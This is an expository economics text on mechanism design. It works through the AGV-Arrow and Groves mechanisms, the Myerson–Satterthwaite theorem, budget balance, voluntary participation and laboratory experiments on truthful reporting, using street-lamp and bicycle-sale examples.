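If Ada's value is 6, she averages 0 by reporting it truthfully and −1.5 by claiming 2. If her value is 2, she averages −1.5 by telling the truth and −2 by claiming 6. If Ben would lose 3, he averages 2.25 by telling the truth and 0.75 by lying. If he would lose 7, he averages 0.75 by telling the truth and 0.25 by lying.

The council always makes the right decision and no money leaves the street, so every outcome in the table is Pareto efficient. The neighbours keep the whole average gain of 0.75. Under any Groves mechanism without a subsidy, they would lose all of it.

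In exchange, honesty is no longer best in every case. Suppose Ben would lose 7 from the lamp and finds out that Ada is going to report 2. He would get 0 by reporting honestly but 3 by claiming −3, because the street would stay dark either way. Ben tells the truth only because he does not know Ada's report, and a false −3 would leave him 4 worse off if she reported 6. The council therefore has to keep the reports secret until it has both.

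Ada and Ben could also do without the AGV-Arrow mechanism, since the fixed price of 4 was already efficient, balanced and honest in dominant strategies. *Incentives and the Existence of Pareto-Optimal Revelation Mechanisms* (d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet, 1990) proves that a mechanism with these three properties exists whenever each agent has only two possible types, as Ada and Ben do, however many agents there are and whatever they believe.

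A third possible value for each neighbour can rule it out. Let Ada's value be 2, 4 or 6 and Ben's loss 3, 5 or 7. The council should build when Ada's value is 4 and Ben's loss is 3, or when Ada's value is 6 and Ben's loss is 3 or 5. As before, if honesty is a dominant strategy, a neighbour's payment must stay the same when they change their report without changing the decision. Changing one report at a time can lead from any case without a lamp to any other without ever building one, and the cases with a lamp are connected in the same way. If the payments also balance, Ada must therefore pay Ben one fixed amount whenever there is a lamp and another whenever there is not. The difference is a single price for the lamp. When Ada's value is 4 and Ben's loss is 3, Ada must be willing to pay that price, so it is at most 4. But when Ada's value is 6 and Ben's loss is 5, Ben must be willing to accept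 the same price, so it would also have to be at least 5, which is impossible.

The AGV-Arrow mechanism still works on this street. If all nine combinations are equally likely, the right decisions are worth 5/9 on average, and the neighbours keep all of it.

### Who would agree to take part

If Ada values the lamp at 2, she expects to lose 1.5. She would refuse to take part if she could, so the mechanism violates the participation constraint. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences concludes that the mechanism is feasible only if participation is mandatory.

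That conclusion applies to people who already know their own types. Before she learns her value, Ada expects to lose 0.75 and Ben expects to gain 1.5. If Ben pays her a fixed 1 for signing up, she expects to gain 0.25 and he expects to gain 0.5, and the payment does not affect what either of them reports later. D'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet (2004), in *Balanced Bayesian Mechanisms*, point out that the parties to many contracts, such as pollution agreements and joint research ventures, often sign before they acquire their private information.

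Once the neighbours know their figures, no fixed payment can make both willing to take part in every case. Ada needs at least 1.5 if her value is 2, but Ben will pay at most 0.75 if his loss is 7. The fixed price of 4 avoids this problem on this street, but efficiency and voluntary participation conflict in many other settings, including ordinary trade.

### When beliefs differ

The council used a probability of 1/2 to work out Ada's payments. Suppose Ada instead thinks that Ben's loss is 3 with probability $q$. If her value is 2, she expects $-3q$ from honesty. From claiming 6 she expects

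$$(2 - 4.5)q - 1.5(1-q) = -1.5 - q,$$

which is higher when $q$ is above 3/4. She then lies, and the council builds a lamp whenever Ben reports −3, even though the lamp does more harm than good. If $q$ is below 1/4, an Ada who values the lamp at 6 does better by claiming 2, because she expects to pay 1.5 for a lamp she will rarely get.

Ben's belief can differ less from the probability the mechanism assumes before he gains by misreporting. If he would lose 7, he does better by claiming −3 whenever he thinks the chance that Ada reports 6 is below 3/7.

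These margins exist only because the possible values have gaps between them. Suppose Ada's value could be anything from 2 to 6 and Ben's loss anything from 3 to 7. If Ada thinks losses around 4 are 10% more likely than the council does, raising her report slightly increases her chance of a lamp, as she sees it, by 10% more than the council charges her for. If she values the lamp at 4, she would therefore claim 4.4.

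*From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (2026) calls a mechanism *prior-free* if its rules do not depend on beliefs about the agents' types. The Clarke mechanism is prior-free, but the AGV-Arrow mechanism is not, because the council must know what the neighbours believe before it can set the payments. Even d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet called independence "very restrictive", because it implies that everybody knows what everybody else believes. They suggested that the agents might use preliminary evidence to agree on a range of acceptable beliefs, and have the central agency reject any announcement outside that range.

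Bergemann and Morris argue in *Robust mechanism design* that the field assumes too much common knowledge. They ask what a designer can achieve if the mechanism has to work whatever the agents believe about each other and about each other's beliefs. When the designer can move money in and out freely, the achievable outcomes are those possible under *ex post* incentive compatibility, which requires honesty to be best for each agent even after it learns everyone's types, provided the others are honest. With private values, this is the same as requiring honesty to be a dominant strategy. A council that wants efficient decisions without assuming anything about beliefs must then generally use a Groves mechanism.

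The equivalence fails in some settings where payments must sum to zero, so a council that also asks about beliefs can sometimes achieve what no dominant-strategy mechanism can. According to the working-paper version, *Robust Mechanism Design* (Morris and Bergemann, 2004), a planner in a quasilinear setting can get the agents to reveal their beliefs in full. For example, the council could ask Ada to forecast Ben's report and pay her according to the forecast's accuracy. But someone has to fund that payment, which is a problem when payments must sum to zero.

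### When one neighbour's value is a clue to the other's

Ada's beliefs about Ben's value may also depend on her own value. Suppose the neighbours have seen plans for the lamp and the council has not. A bright lamp would usually be worth 6 to Ada and −7 to Ben, and a dim one 2 to Ada and −3 to Ben. The pairs (6, −7) and (2, −3) each have probability 0.4, and the pairs (6, −3) and (2, −7) each have probability 0.1.

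Each figure is still equally likely on its own, so the council might keep the old payments. But if Ada values the lamp at 2, she now thinks Ben's loss is 3 with probability 0.8, which is above 3/4, so she claims 6. If she values it at 6, she thinks that probability is 0.2, which is below 1/4, so she claims 2.

The council could instead calculate each payment from the beliefs that go with the reported value. Ada would then pay only 0.6 for reporting 6, because if her value really were 6, she would expect a lamp one time in five. But if her value is 2, she expects a lamp four times in five when she reports 6. That is worth 1.6 to her, so she gains 1 by lying.

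The fixed price of 4 still works, because it does not depend on beliefs. With more possible types, there may be no such solution. D'Aspremont and colleagues showed that, for two agents, there are whole regions of beliefs for which no mechanism is efficient, balanced and incentive compatible, even in the weaker Bayesian sense. They began with a problem like the three-value example, which has no balanced solution in dominant strategies, and assumed that each agent knows the other's type for certain. Averaging over the other's types then no longer helps, because each agent considers only one type possible, so honesty has to be best in each case separately. The impossibility still holds if the agents are only almost certain.

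With three or more agents and finitely many types, the same paper reaches the opposite result, that an efficient, balanced and Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism exists for nearly all beliefs. Agents whose types are related know something about each other, so the designer can compare their reports. When two agents contradict each other, the designer cannot tell which one is lying, but a third agent's report can help identify the liar.

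The designer can start with a Groves mechanism and then balance the payments. The second step relies on a requirement that d'Aspremont and colleagues call condition C. It holds if the designer can collect any total from the agents, even one that varies with their reports, without giving anyone a reason to lie. The designer can balance every Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism if and only if this condition holds. *Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, a survey by the same three economists, found that this two-part construction is nearly always available.

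Condition C holds if at least one agent's beliefs do not depend on its own type. The original street, where the types are independent, shows why. Under the simplest Groves mechanism, Ada pays 3 at (6, −3), Ben receives 6, and the council is 3 short. To balance the budget, Ada covers the missing 3, and in return Ben pays her 1.5, the average shortfall given her report, whenever she reports 6. On net, Ada pays Ben 4.5 if the lamp goes up, and Ben pays Ada 1.5 if she reports 6 and he reports −7. Neither pays if she reports 2.

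The additions cost Ada nothing on average, whatever she reports. Ben's addition depends only on Ada's report, so his payments still follow a Groves rule. Honesty therefore remains a dominant strategy for him, and only Ada's honesty now depends on beliefs.

With two agents, condition C holds only if the types are independent. With three or more, the designer can also use bets. On the street with the bright and dim lamps, suppose Ada bets with Dora, who does not care about the lamp. If Ada reports 2, she wins $x$ from Dora when Ben reports −3 and loses $x$ when he reports −7. If she reports 6, the bet is reversed. Ada expects to win $0.6x$ if she is honest and to lose $0.6x$ if she lies, so a large enough $x$ keeps her honest under almost any decision rule, including an inefficient one. Ben could not take Dora's place, because he would choose his report to win the bet.

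The bet can become absurdly large, though. If Ada's value shifted her estimate of Ben's loss only from 0.49 to 0.51, the same incentive would require a bet 30 times as large. The council would also have to know these probabilities precisely.

Common shocks are another source of correlation. If crime rises across the town, everyone may want more lamps. In *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, Hellwig (2021) studies people whose values are independent once such a shock is known, and shows that a generalised AGV mechanism is still efficient and balanced. But he finds that no mechanism can combine efficiency and balance with a requirement he calls weak robustness.

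### Reports that arrive over time

Secret reports are hard to maintain when a group makes decisions year after year. People see last year's decision and learn from it.

If even one report is public, the AGV-Arrow payments can fail to make honesty the best choice. Suppose Ada reports first and Ben hears her. If she says 2, there will be no lamp, and Ben gets 3 by claiming −3 whether or not it is true. If Ada's true value is 2, she can foresee this. She will lose 3 for certain if she is honest, but if she claims 6, Ben has no reason to lie and she loses only 2 on average. So she claims 6, and the council may build a lamp that does more harm than good.

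*An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2013) solves this problem for decisions over many periods. Its mechanism pays each agent the change that its latest report makes to the others' expected value, given everything already reported. When Ada says 6, Ben's expected value falls from −0.75 to −1.5, so she owes him 0.75. If Ben then says −3, Ada's expected value rises from 3 to 6, so she owes him another 3 and pays 3.75 in total. If he says −7, her expected value falls from 3 to 0, so he owes her 3 and pays 2.25 after subtracting the 0.75 she owes him. If Ada says 2, she receives 0.75 whatever Ben reports.

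These are the payments from the two-part construction, plus a fixed 0.75 from Ben to Ada. If Ada reports first and Ben reports after hearing her, neither has a reason to lie.

Athey and Segal first assume private values and build an efficient mechanism whose payments do not balance. They then balance the payments by also assuming that no agent's private information directly affects how another agent's information develops. They also show that the mechanism can be self-enforcing if the agents are patient enough and their types keep changing so that every combination eventually recurs. An agent who refused to pay this year would lose the benefits of cooperating later, so no court or council has to collect the money.

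### Streets with more than two neighbours

In the two-person mechanism, before Ada knows her value, reporting it honestly guarantees her the same average payoff whether or not Ben is honest. Any change in his report that alters the value she can expect from the decision alters what she pays him by the same amount. Honesty gives Ben the same guarantee.

Each neighbour can secure their honest payoff by telling the truth, so they must get at least that much in any equilibrium. The two honest payoffs add up to 0.75, the most the street can produce, and no money comes in from outside, so every equilibrium must lead to the efficient decision.

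Larger groups lack this protection. Eva, Finn and Gus live on another street, and each independently has an equal chance of gaining 4 from a lamp or losing 6. The council should build if at least two of them would gain. The total value to Finn and Gus averages 1 if Eva reports 4 and 2 if she reports −6. Honesty is an equilibrium here, by the general proof.

But suppose everyone always reports −6. If Eva alone switches to 4, there is still no lamp, and she receives 1 less. She is therefore better off reporting −6 even if she wants the lamp, and so are the others. The lamp is never built, and they miss an average gain of 2.25. Under a Groves mechanism, a report that does not change the decision does not change the agent's own payment either, so Eva could tell the truth without losing money. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet proved that Groves mechanisms have no inefficient equilibria of this kind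 when the decision is a matter of degree, such as a lamp's brightness, and the total value is smooth with a single peak. D'Aspremont and colleagues report that, in nearly all environments, the designer can replace a balanced Bayesian mechanism with an equivalent one that has only one equilibrium.

Neighbours can also lie together. Suppose Eva would gain 4 from the lamp, Finn would lose 6, and each knows the other's value. If both are honest, the lamp goes up when Gus wants it. If Eva claims −6, it never goes up. She loses 2 on average from not having the lamp but receives 1 more from the mechanism, so she is 1 worse off. Finn avoids an average loss of 3 and pays half of Eva's extra 1, so he gains 2.5. If he pays her 1.5 to lie, both gain, while Gus loses 2.5 on average.

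The problem arises because the mechanism adds up Eva's effects on Finn and Gus and splits the resulting payment equally between them. Finn benefits from her lie and Gus suffers from it, but each pays 0.5. Safronov's *Coalition-proof full efficient implementation* instead has each pair of agents compensate each other directly for the effects of their reports. Under certain conditions, this gives an honest agent the same guarantee that Ada and Ben had. A group of liars then cannot take anything from the honest agents on average, so it can gain only by increasing the total, which is already at its maximum when everybody is honest.

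*From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* includes this guarantee in its definition of success. An honest agent must get at least the average payoff they would get if everyone were honest, whatever the others do. The AGV-Arrow mechanism does not provide this guarantee on Eva's street. She averages 0.75 if everyone is honest, but if Finn and Gus always report −6, an honest Eva loses 0.5 on average.

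## A sale between one buyer and one seller

Ada and Ben had to accept whatever the council decided. In an ordinary sale, either side can refuse to trade, so a mechanism also has to make taking part worthwhile for both.

Suppose Ivy owns a bicycle that Hal might buy. The bicycle is worth $v$ to Hal, and giving it up costs Ivy $c$. Each figure is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1 (in hundreds of euros, say), the two are independent, and each person knows only their own. A sale is efficient when $v$ exceeds $c$. If the right decision always came about, the average gain would be

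$$\int_0^1\!\int_0^v (v-c)\,dc\,dv = \tfrac16.$$

### What "willing to take part" means

A participation constraint depends on what people know when they decide whether to join. An *ex ante* constraint applies before they learn their own figures, and an *interim* constraint applies when they know their own figure but not the other person's. An *ex post* constraint is the strictest because it requires that nobody lose in any case that can arise. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) uses the interim version, which suits a seller who knows what her bicycle is worth to her before she starts to bargain.

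The constraint also depends on what happens to someone who stays out. If Ivy stays out, she keeps a bicycle worth $c$ to her, so her payoffs below are measured relative to keeping it. In other cases, the payoff from staying out depends on the mechanism's result. *Efficient Mechanism Design* (Krishna and Perry, 1998) gives the example of an auction for a valuable technology, where a firm that refuses to bid may still suffer when a competitor wins.

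### Groves payments need a subsidy as large as the gain

The Clarke mechanism would charge Ivy $v$ whenever she kept her own bicycle, just as it charged Ben for keeping the street dark, so she would refuse to join. But the Groves family allows other choices of $h$, and Krishna and Perry give a general way to pick one. The designer finds each agent's most reluctant type, the one with the least to gain from joining, and sets $h$ so that this type just breaks even.

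The most reluctant types are a Hal with $v = 0$ and an Ivy with $c = 1$. They would never trade, so they break even if they pay and receive nothing. With payments set this way, Hal pays $c$ and Ivy receives $v$ if there is a sale, and otherwise neither pays nor receives anything. Honesty is a dominant strategy, and each of them gains $v - c$ from every sale, so even the ex post constraint holds.

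Ivy receives more than Hal pays, so an outsider has to supply the difference. If $v = 0.8$ and $c = 0.5$, that difference is 0.3. On average it is 1/6, which is the whole gain from trade.

### AGV-Arrow payments balance, but most buyers would refuse

Under the AGV-Arrow mechanism, Hal pays Ivy

$$\frac{v^2}{2} + \frac{1-c^2}{2}$$

whether or not he gets the bicycle. The first part is the expected cost to Ivy of Hal's report, and the second is the expected value to Hal of Ivy's report. If $v = 0.6$ and $c = 0.8$, Hal pays 0.36 and goes home on foot.

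Hal gets the bicycle with probability $v$, so it is worth $v^2$ to him on average, and he expects to pay $v^2/2 + 1/3$. His expected payoff is therefore

$$\frac{v^2}{2} - \frac13,$$

which is negative whenever $v$ is below about 0.82. Ivy expects $(1-c)^2/2 + 1/6$, which is never less than 1/6.

No fixed payment from Ivy to Hal would make both willing to join in every case. Hal needs 1/3 if his value is 0, and Ivy can spare only 1/6 if her cost is 1. The shortfall of 1/6 equals the amount the outsider had to supply under the Groves payments. If they could sign up before Hal learned his value and Ivy her cost, a payment of 1/4 from Ivy to Hal would leave each expecting to gain 1/12.

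Hal is the one who objects partly because the calculation above counts selling as a loss of $c$ to Ivy. If the designer instead counts keeping the bicycle as a benefit of $c$ to her, Hal's payment falls by 1/2 in every case. Hal then always expects to gain at least 1/6, and Ivy expects to lose 1/3 if her cost is 1, so the gap is still 1/6.

### Why the gaps match

If Hal's value rose slightly and he kept making his old report, he would gain the increase every time he got the bicycle. So if honesty is optimal, his expected payoff must rise with $v$ at a rate equal to his chance of buying. Under the efficient rule that chance is $v$, so his expected payoff must be $v^2/2$ plus a constant. By the same reasoning, Ivy's must be $(1-c)^2/2$ plus a constant.

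This holds for every efficient and Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism. The designer's payments can change only the two constants, which are the payoffs of a Hal with $v=0$ and an Ivy with $c=1$. If joining is voluntary, neither constant can be negative. The averages of $v^2/2$ and $(1-c)^2/2$ are 1/6 each, so Hal and Ivy must together expect at least 1/3. Trade produces only 1/6 on average, so at least another 1/6 has to come from outside.

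*A characterization of efficient, bayesian incentive compatible mechanisms* (Williams, 1999) shows that this pattern is general. Any efficient and Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism gives agents who know their own type the same expected payoffs as some Groves mechanism. Moving from dominant strategies to Bayesian incentives lets the designer shift money between different combinations of reports, which is how AGV-Arrow balances the budget, but it does not reduce the average payoff the designer has to leave each type.

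Krishna and Perry derive a test from the same fact, for agents whose types are independent and fill a continuous range. Among efficient mechanisms that agents would join voluntarily, the Groves version based on each agent's most reluctant type collects the most money on average. So a balanced voluntary mechanism exists if and only if that version runs no deficit on average. If so, the designer can use AGV-Arrow and add fixed payments between the agents. Hal and Ivy's sale fails the test, because the Groves version runs a deficit of $v-c$ on every sale.

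The *Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem* applies to one buyer and one seller with independent valuations. The seller's valuation can fall anywhere in one interval and the buyer's anywhere in another, and the interiors of the intervals overlap. Under these conditions, no mechanism can be efficient, Bayesian incentive compatible and voluntary in the interim sense without outside money. By the revelation principle, this holds for any form of haggling as well as for sealed reports.

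The theorem comes with a price tag. Let $F_S(t)$ be the probability that the seller's cost is at most $t$, and $F_B(t)$ the probability that the buyer's value is. The smallest subsidy that makes efficient voluntary trade possible is

$$\int_{a}^{b} \big(1-F_B(t)\big)\,F_S(t)\,dt,$$

where $a$ is the buyer's lowest possible value and $b$ the seller's highest possible cost. The integrand is the probability that both would accept a price of $t$. For Hal and Ivy, it is $(1-t)t$, and the integral is 1/6.

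The subsidy can be less than the whole gain. If Hal's value were spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, the average gain would be about 0.52 and the subsidy about 0.27. If Hal's value were spread from 1 to 2, they could always trade at a price of 1 and would need no subsidy.

### The best that voluntary trade can do

If nobody will pay a subsidy, some worthwhile sales have to go. It is possible to work out which ones.

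A sale at value $v$ and cost $c$ produces a gain of $d = v-c$. But allowing it raises what the mechanism must leave to every Hal with a higher value and every Ivy with a lower cost, since each could imitate the Hal or Ivy in this sale. These Hals make up a share $1-v$ of possible values and these Ivys a share $c$ of possible costs, so each sale commits the mechanism to paying out $(1-v)+c = 1-d$. The budget can balance only if $d$ averages at least 1/2 over all sales.

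Under the efficient rule, $d$ averages 1/3. Giving up the sales with the smallest gains raises the average with the least loss. If sales happen only when $d$ is above a threshold $k$, the average is $(1+2k)/3$, which reaches 1/2 at $k = 1/4$. So the best feasible rule is to trade only when $v$ exceeds $c$ by at least 1/4. Its expected gain is $9/64$, about 84% of the possible gain.

In a simple bargaining game, Hal and Ivy each name a price, and if Hal's is higher they trade at the average of the two. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which Hal names $\frac23 v + \frac1{12}$ and Ivy names $\frac23 c + \frac14$. If $v = 0.9$ and $c = 0.3$, Hal offers about 0.68, Ivy asks 0.45, and they trade at about 0.57. If $v = 0.6$ and $c = 0.4$, Hal offers about 0.48 and Ivy asks about 0.52, so they don't trade, even though a sale would be worth 0.2. Myerson and Satterthwaite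 proved that no voluntary bargaining game without a subsidy has an equilibrium with a higher average gain.

They also worked out how a broker who controlled the trade would maximise profit. The broker offers Hal the bicycle at $c + \frac12$ and offers Ivy $v - \frac12$ for it, so the two trade only when $v$ exceeds $c$ by at least 1/2.

| Rule | When they trade | Average gain | Outside money | Voluntary? |
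|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groves, reluctant types break even | $v > c$ | 0.167 | 0.167 supplied | yes |
| AGV-Arrow | $v > c$ | 0.167 | none | no |
| Best balanced rule | $v > c + \frac14$ | 0.141 | none | yes |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | $v > \frac12 > c$ | 0.125 | none | yes |
| Profit-seeking broker | $v > c + \frac12$ | 0.083 | 0.042 taken out | yes |

The fixed price does better than the theorem might suggest. It gets three quarters of the possible gain, as it did for the lamp when values could fall anywhere in a range, and nobody has to compute an equilibrium. The bidding game gets another 9 percentage points, but only if Hal and Ivy share the right beliefs and settle on the right equilibrium. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that, for other distributions, the fixed price loses at most half of the possible gain when the seller's median cost is below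 the buyer's median value.

### When the conflict disappears

The original street lamp example was also a sale, in which Ada was the buyer and Ben was the seller of a dark street. The fixed price of 4 was efficient, balanced and voluntary because each neighbour had only two possible figures. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a similar example and warn that it is fragile. The theorem applies if the figures have any chance, however small, of falling anywhere in the overlapping intervals.

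But the damage is also small. Suppose that one time in a million Ada's value falls somewhere else between 2 and 6, and that Ben's loss falls somewhere else between 3 and 7 equally rarely. Making the right decision in every case would now take an average subsidy of about 0.75, the whole gain. The fixed price of 4 would still need no subsidy and would go wrong only in those rare cases. Only perfect efficiency is expensive, so a council that can accept rare mistakes hardly needs to worry about the theorem here.

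Divided ownership is a more robust way around the problem. In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) consider partners who each own a share of something and want one of them to end up with all of it. Suppose Hal and Ivy own the bicycle jointly, and their values for it are again independent and uniform from 0 to 1. A partner with a high value will probably buy, and one with a low value will probably sell. The partner most reluctant to take part has a value in between and expects to end up, on average, with the same share they started with. They have no reason to exaggerate their value in either direction, so the mechanism doesn't need to give them as much.

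With two partners who own shares $r_1$ and $r_2$, the calculation used for the sale shows that they must together expect to gain at least

$$\frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2}{2} - \frac16.$$

Giving the bicycle to whoever values it more produces an average gain of 1/6, however the partners divide the shares. If Ivy owns everything, the requirement is 1/3, as before. With equal shares, the requirement is only 1/12, so the mechanism has a surplus. The gain covers the requirement as long as neither partner owns more than about 79%.

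Cramton and colleagues prove that equal shares work for any common distribution of values and any number of partners, and that sole ownership never does. They also give an auction that works whenever any mechanism can. Each partner bids, the highest bidder gets the item, and everyone pays their own bid minus the average of the others' bids. If the shares are unequal, the partners first make side payments to compensate the larger owners. With two equal partners and uniform values, each bids half the square of their value, and the payments equal those of the AGV-Arrow mechanism when keeping the bicycle counts as a benefit.

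Their study grew out of a plan by the US Federal Communications Commission to hand out cellular-telephone licences by lottery. Even if the winner can resell the licence, resale cannot be fully efficient, because the winner is a sole owner. The applicants would do better to pool their claims as equal partners before the draw and then hold the auction among themselves. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) extends the question to two agents who negotiate over two assets at once.

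If nobody owns the item at the start, efficiency, budget balance and voluntary participation may not conflict. An airline that bids for an unowned take-off slot and loses is no worse off. Krishna and Perry show that when staying out is worth nothing and no agent dislikes any outcome, an efficient, balanced and voluntary mechanism always exists. The three airlines that lost 20 under the Clarke mechanism with rebates could therefore avoid that loss on average, provided the designer knew their beliefs and required only Bayesian honesty.

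More traders also help. Cramton and colleagues cite a calculation by Thomas Gresik and Satterthwaite in which six buyers and six sellers with uniform values realise 99.31% of the possible gain. Public goods are harder. Suppose a lamp costs 10 and three residents value it at 6, 5 and 4. Only the first resident's report changes the decision, so the Clarke mechanism collects 1 towards the cost of 10. If each resident's value might have been as low as zero, Krishna and Perry's result implies that no efficient voluntary mechanism can collect more on average, so the residents cannot always cover the cost.

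Making participation compulsory also removes the conflict, since AGV-Arrow then works as designed. But Hal still pays 1/3 on average even if he has no use for a bicycle. That may be acceptable for a tax or between divisions of one firm, but it would be strange in a shop. Finally, the theorem assumes quasilinear preferences. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* drops that assumption and finds that one buyer and one seller can sometimes trade efficiently without a subsidy if they are risk-averse or if their wealth affects what they would pay.

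### Smaller subsidies when types have gaps

The Groves version is the cheapest efficient voluntary mechanism only if the possible types are connected. When there are gaps between types, a designer can spend less, and recent work shows how to compute the best payments.

Kinoshita, Osogami and Miyaguchi (2024), in *Socially efficient mechanism on the minimum budget*, look for payments that make honesty a dominant strategy and ensure that nobody ever loses, at the lowest cost to the organiser, when each agent has a finite list of possible types. With the other agents' reports held fixed, two kinds of limit apply to what the organiser can charge an agent of a given type. The charge cannot exceed the agent's value for the resulting decision, and it cannot exceed the charge for another type by so much that the agent would rather report that type. If each type is a point on a map and each limit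 is the length of a road, the highest possible charge for a type is the length of the shortest route to it from a fixed starting point.

On the original street, suppose Ben reports −3. If Ada's value is 2, she gets no lamp and pays nothing. If it is 6, she gets the lamp, and both limits allow a charge of 6. Ben has to receive at least 3 when the lamp goes up, and 3 is enough for him to report truthfully. So at (6, −3) the council collects 6, pays out 3 and keeps 3. The cheapest voluntary Groves mechanism charges Ada 3 and pays Ben 6, so the council has to add 3. Both mechanisms make the same decisions and rely on dominant strategies, but the council ends up 6 better off with the first. It knows that Ada's value is never between 2 and 6 and Ben's loss is never between 3 and 7, which lets it charge Ada 3 more and pay Ben 3 less.

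Kinoshita and colleagues found that their mechanism needed less money than the best Groves mechanism on most of the random problems they tested.

Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm (2025), in *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces*, extend the idea to types that come in several separate clusters, each of which may be continuous. In their example, a bidder wants either item A or item B but not both, and the auctioneer knows the bidder would pay at least 4 for the one she wants. She bids 5 for A, while one rival bids 3 for B and another bids 1 for A. The Clarke charge is 1, and the Groves version based on her most reluctant type charges 2. But the auctioneer could charge her 4 for whichever item she wins. She would still have no reason to lie, because she always outbids her rivals for the item she wants and the other is worthless to her.

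Payments within each cluster must still follow a Groves formula, and only the constant can differ between clusters. The extra revenue therefore depends on the designer being right about the gaps. If the bidder would actually pay only 3.5 for item A, she will decline a charge of 4, and the item will go to the rival who values it at 1.

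## Laboratory groups using the two mechanisms

Under the Clarke mechanism, Ben does best by reporting his true value, whatever Ada reports. A real person in his position might not notice this. To test whether people do, experimenters assign each subject a value, which they can then compare with the subject's report. They pay subjects according to these values, so a subject with a value of −7 loses €7 if the group adopts the project.

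Such an experiment can show how well the theorems predict what people do, but it cannot refute them, because they are about agents who want as much money as possible and who find the report that gets it. A subject who lies has either missed the best report or wanted something besides money. Experimenters usually tell the subjects how likely each value is, so the experiment doesn't test AGV-Arrow's assumption that agents share these beliefs. Real neighbours may not share them.

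### Exaggeration under the Clarke mechanism

In *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000) ran simple tests of the pivotal mechanism in which groups of five or ten decided on a project. Each subject drew a value between −10 and 10 and could report any amount in that range, to the cent. According to the summary in *Flip a coin or vote?* (Hoffmann and Renes, 2021), only about 10% of the reports matched the subject's value exactly, and most of those came from one subject, but almost all the reports had the right sign. *The pivotal mechanism revisited* adds that the subjects did not become more honest over time. Attiyeh and colleagues left the reason open, but they concluded that the mechanism did not deserve further practical consideration.

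One possible reason is that exaggeration often costs nothing. Suppose five people all report 10 if they like the project and −10 if they don't. The group then adopts the project whenever at least three of them like it. If the split is three to two, the other four reports cancel out for each member of the majority, so nobody pays a charge. Nobody could gain by switching to the truth either, so this is a Nash equilibrium in which the Clarke mechanism works as a majority vote. If all values between −10 and 10 are equally likely, this vote still achieves about 90% of the possible gain.

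Hoffmann and Renes also mention that the mechanism in this experiment was no more efficient than sincere majority voting would be in theory, which fits this result. Attiyeh and colleagues tested the Clarke mechanism, whose charges depend on what the others actually report, but Hoffmann and Renes describe the experiment as a test of AGV-Arrow and treat "pivot mechanism" as another name for AGV-Arrow.

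Kawagoe and Mori (2001), in *Can the Pivotal Mechanism Induce Truth-Telling?*, also studied a yes-or-no decision about a public project. They point out that the pivotal mechanism's incentive for honesty is weak, because in any particular situation some other report does just as well as the truth. They argue that this makes it hard for subjects to see that honesty is the only dominant strategy. When they gave subjects detailed payoff tables along with the abstract rule, nearly half played the dominant strategy.

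In later experiments in Japan, a detailed payoff table made subjects much more truthful, but practising the payoff calculations beforehand had almost no effect. Subjects behave similarly in second-price auctions, which are Clarke mechanisms for a single item. John Kagel and Dan Levin found in 1993 that only about 27% of bids matched the bidder's value.

### Making lies costly or honesty obvious

If people misreport because some lies don't lower their payoff, they should be more honest when every lie does. The decision about a lamp's brightness is such a case. With three neighbours and the quadratic values used earlier, a neighbour who overstates their favourite brightness by $\delta$ moves the lamp by $\delta/3$ and loses $\delta^2/6$, whatever the others report. Overstating by 3, for example, lowers their payoff by 1.5. Honest reporting is therefore the only Nash equilibrium.

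Saijo, Cason and Sjostrom (2003), in *Secure Implementation Experiments*, tested two mechanisms that make honesty a dominant strategy. One has many Nash equilibria and the other has only one. Subjects played the dominant strategy clearly more often under the mechanism with one equilibrium.

The comparison supports Kawagoe and Mori's explanation, but it leaves open how the extra equilibria lead subjects to lie. Subjects may settle into a bad equilibrium because they expect others to exaggerate, or they may never lose money by lying and so never learn to stop. Both can happen only where some lies don't lower the liar's payoff, so changing the number of equilibria changes both at once. In the brightness example, small lies also make little difference to the payoff, since overstating by 0.3 lowers it by only 0.015.

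Another explanation is that people find it hard to see that honesty is their best choice. Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard in 2017. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, at any point where the agent could depart from it, the worst result from keeping to it is at least as good as the best result from departing. A mechanism that gives every agent such a strategy is *obviously strategy-proof*.

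On the original street, the Clarke mechanism fails this test because of Ben. If he would lose 7 from the lamp, an honest report could leave him at −6, and a false report of −3 could leave him at −2. He has to compare the two reports separately for each figure Ada might give:

| Ada's report | Ben reports −7 | Ben reports −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −6 | −7 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 |

If he hears Ada's report before he answers, he needs to look at only one row, and honesty becomes obviously dominant for him, as it is for Ada. But if her value could be anything from 2 to 6, she would again have to work through the cases when going first. With a value of 5, honesty might bring her 0 and a claim of 6 might bring her 2.

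The fixed price of 4 passes the test for both neighbours. Refusing a bad deal guarantees 0, and accepting a good one never leaves a neighbour below 0. A rising-price auction, which ends when one bidder is left, also passes. While the price is below a bidder's value, a bidder who plans to leave at that value can't make a loss by staying in, and leaving brings nothing. A sealed-bid second-price auction has the same winner and price but fails the test. In Li's experiment, subjects followed the dominant strategy more often in the rising-price auction than in the sealed-bid one.

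The wording of the choices can also affect truthfulness. In an experimental game about a labour market, subjects answered more truthfully when the messages were worded so that a false answer was an explicit lie than when the labels were neutral. This effect may help mechanisms in which people report their values directly, but a theory that assumes agents care only about money cannot explain it.

Even when the Clarke mechanism leads to good decisions, its charges can cancel out the benefit. *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (2018) compares it with voluntary contributions to a yes-or-no project. Each subject knew what everyone else would gain. The Clarke mechanism did better at producing efficient decisions, but voluntary contributions did better on Pareto efficiency and on leaving nobody worse off for taking part.

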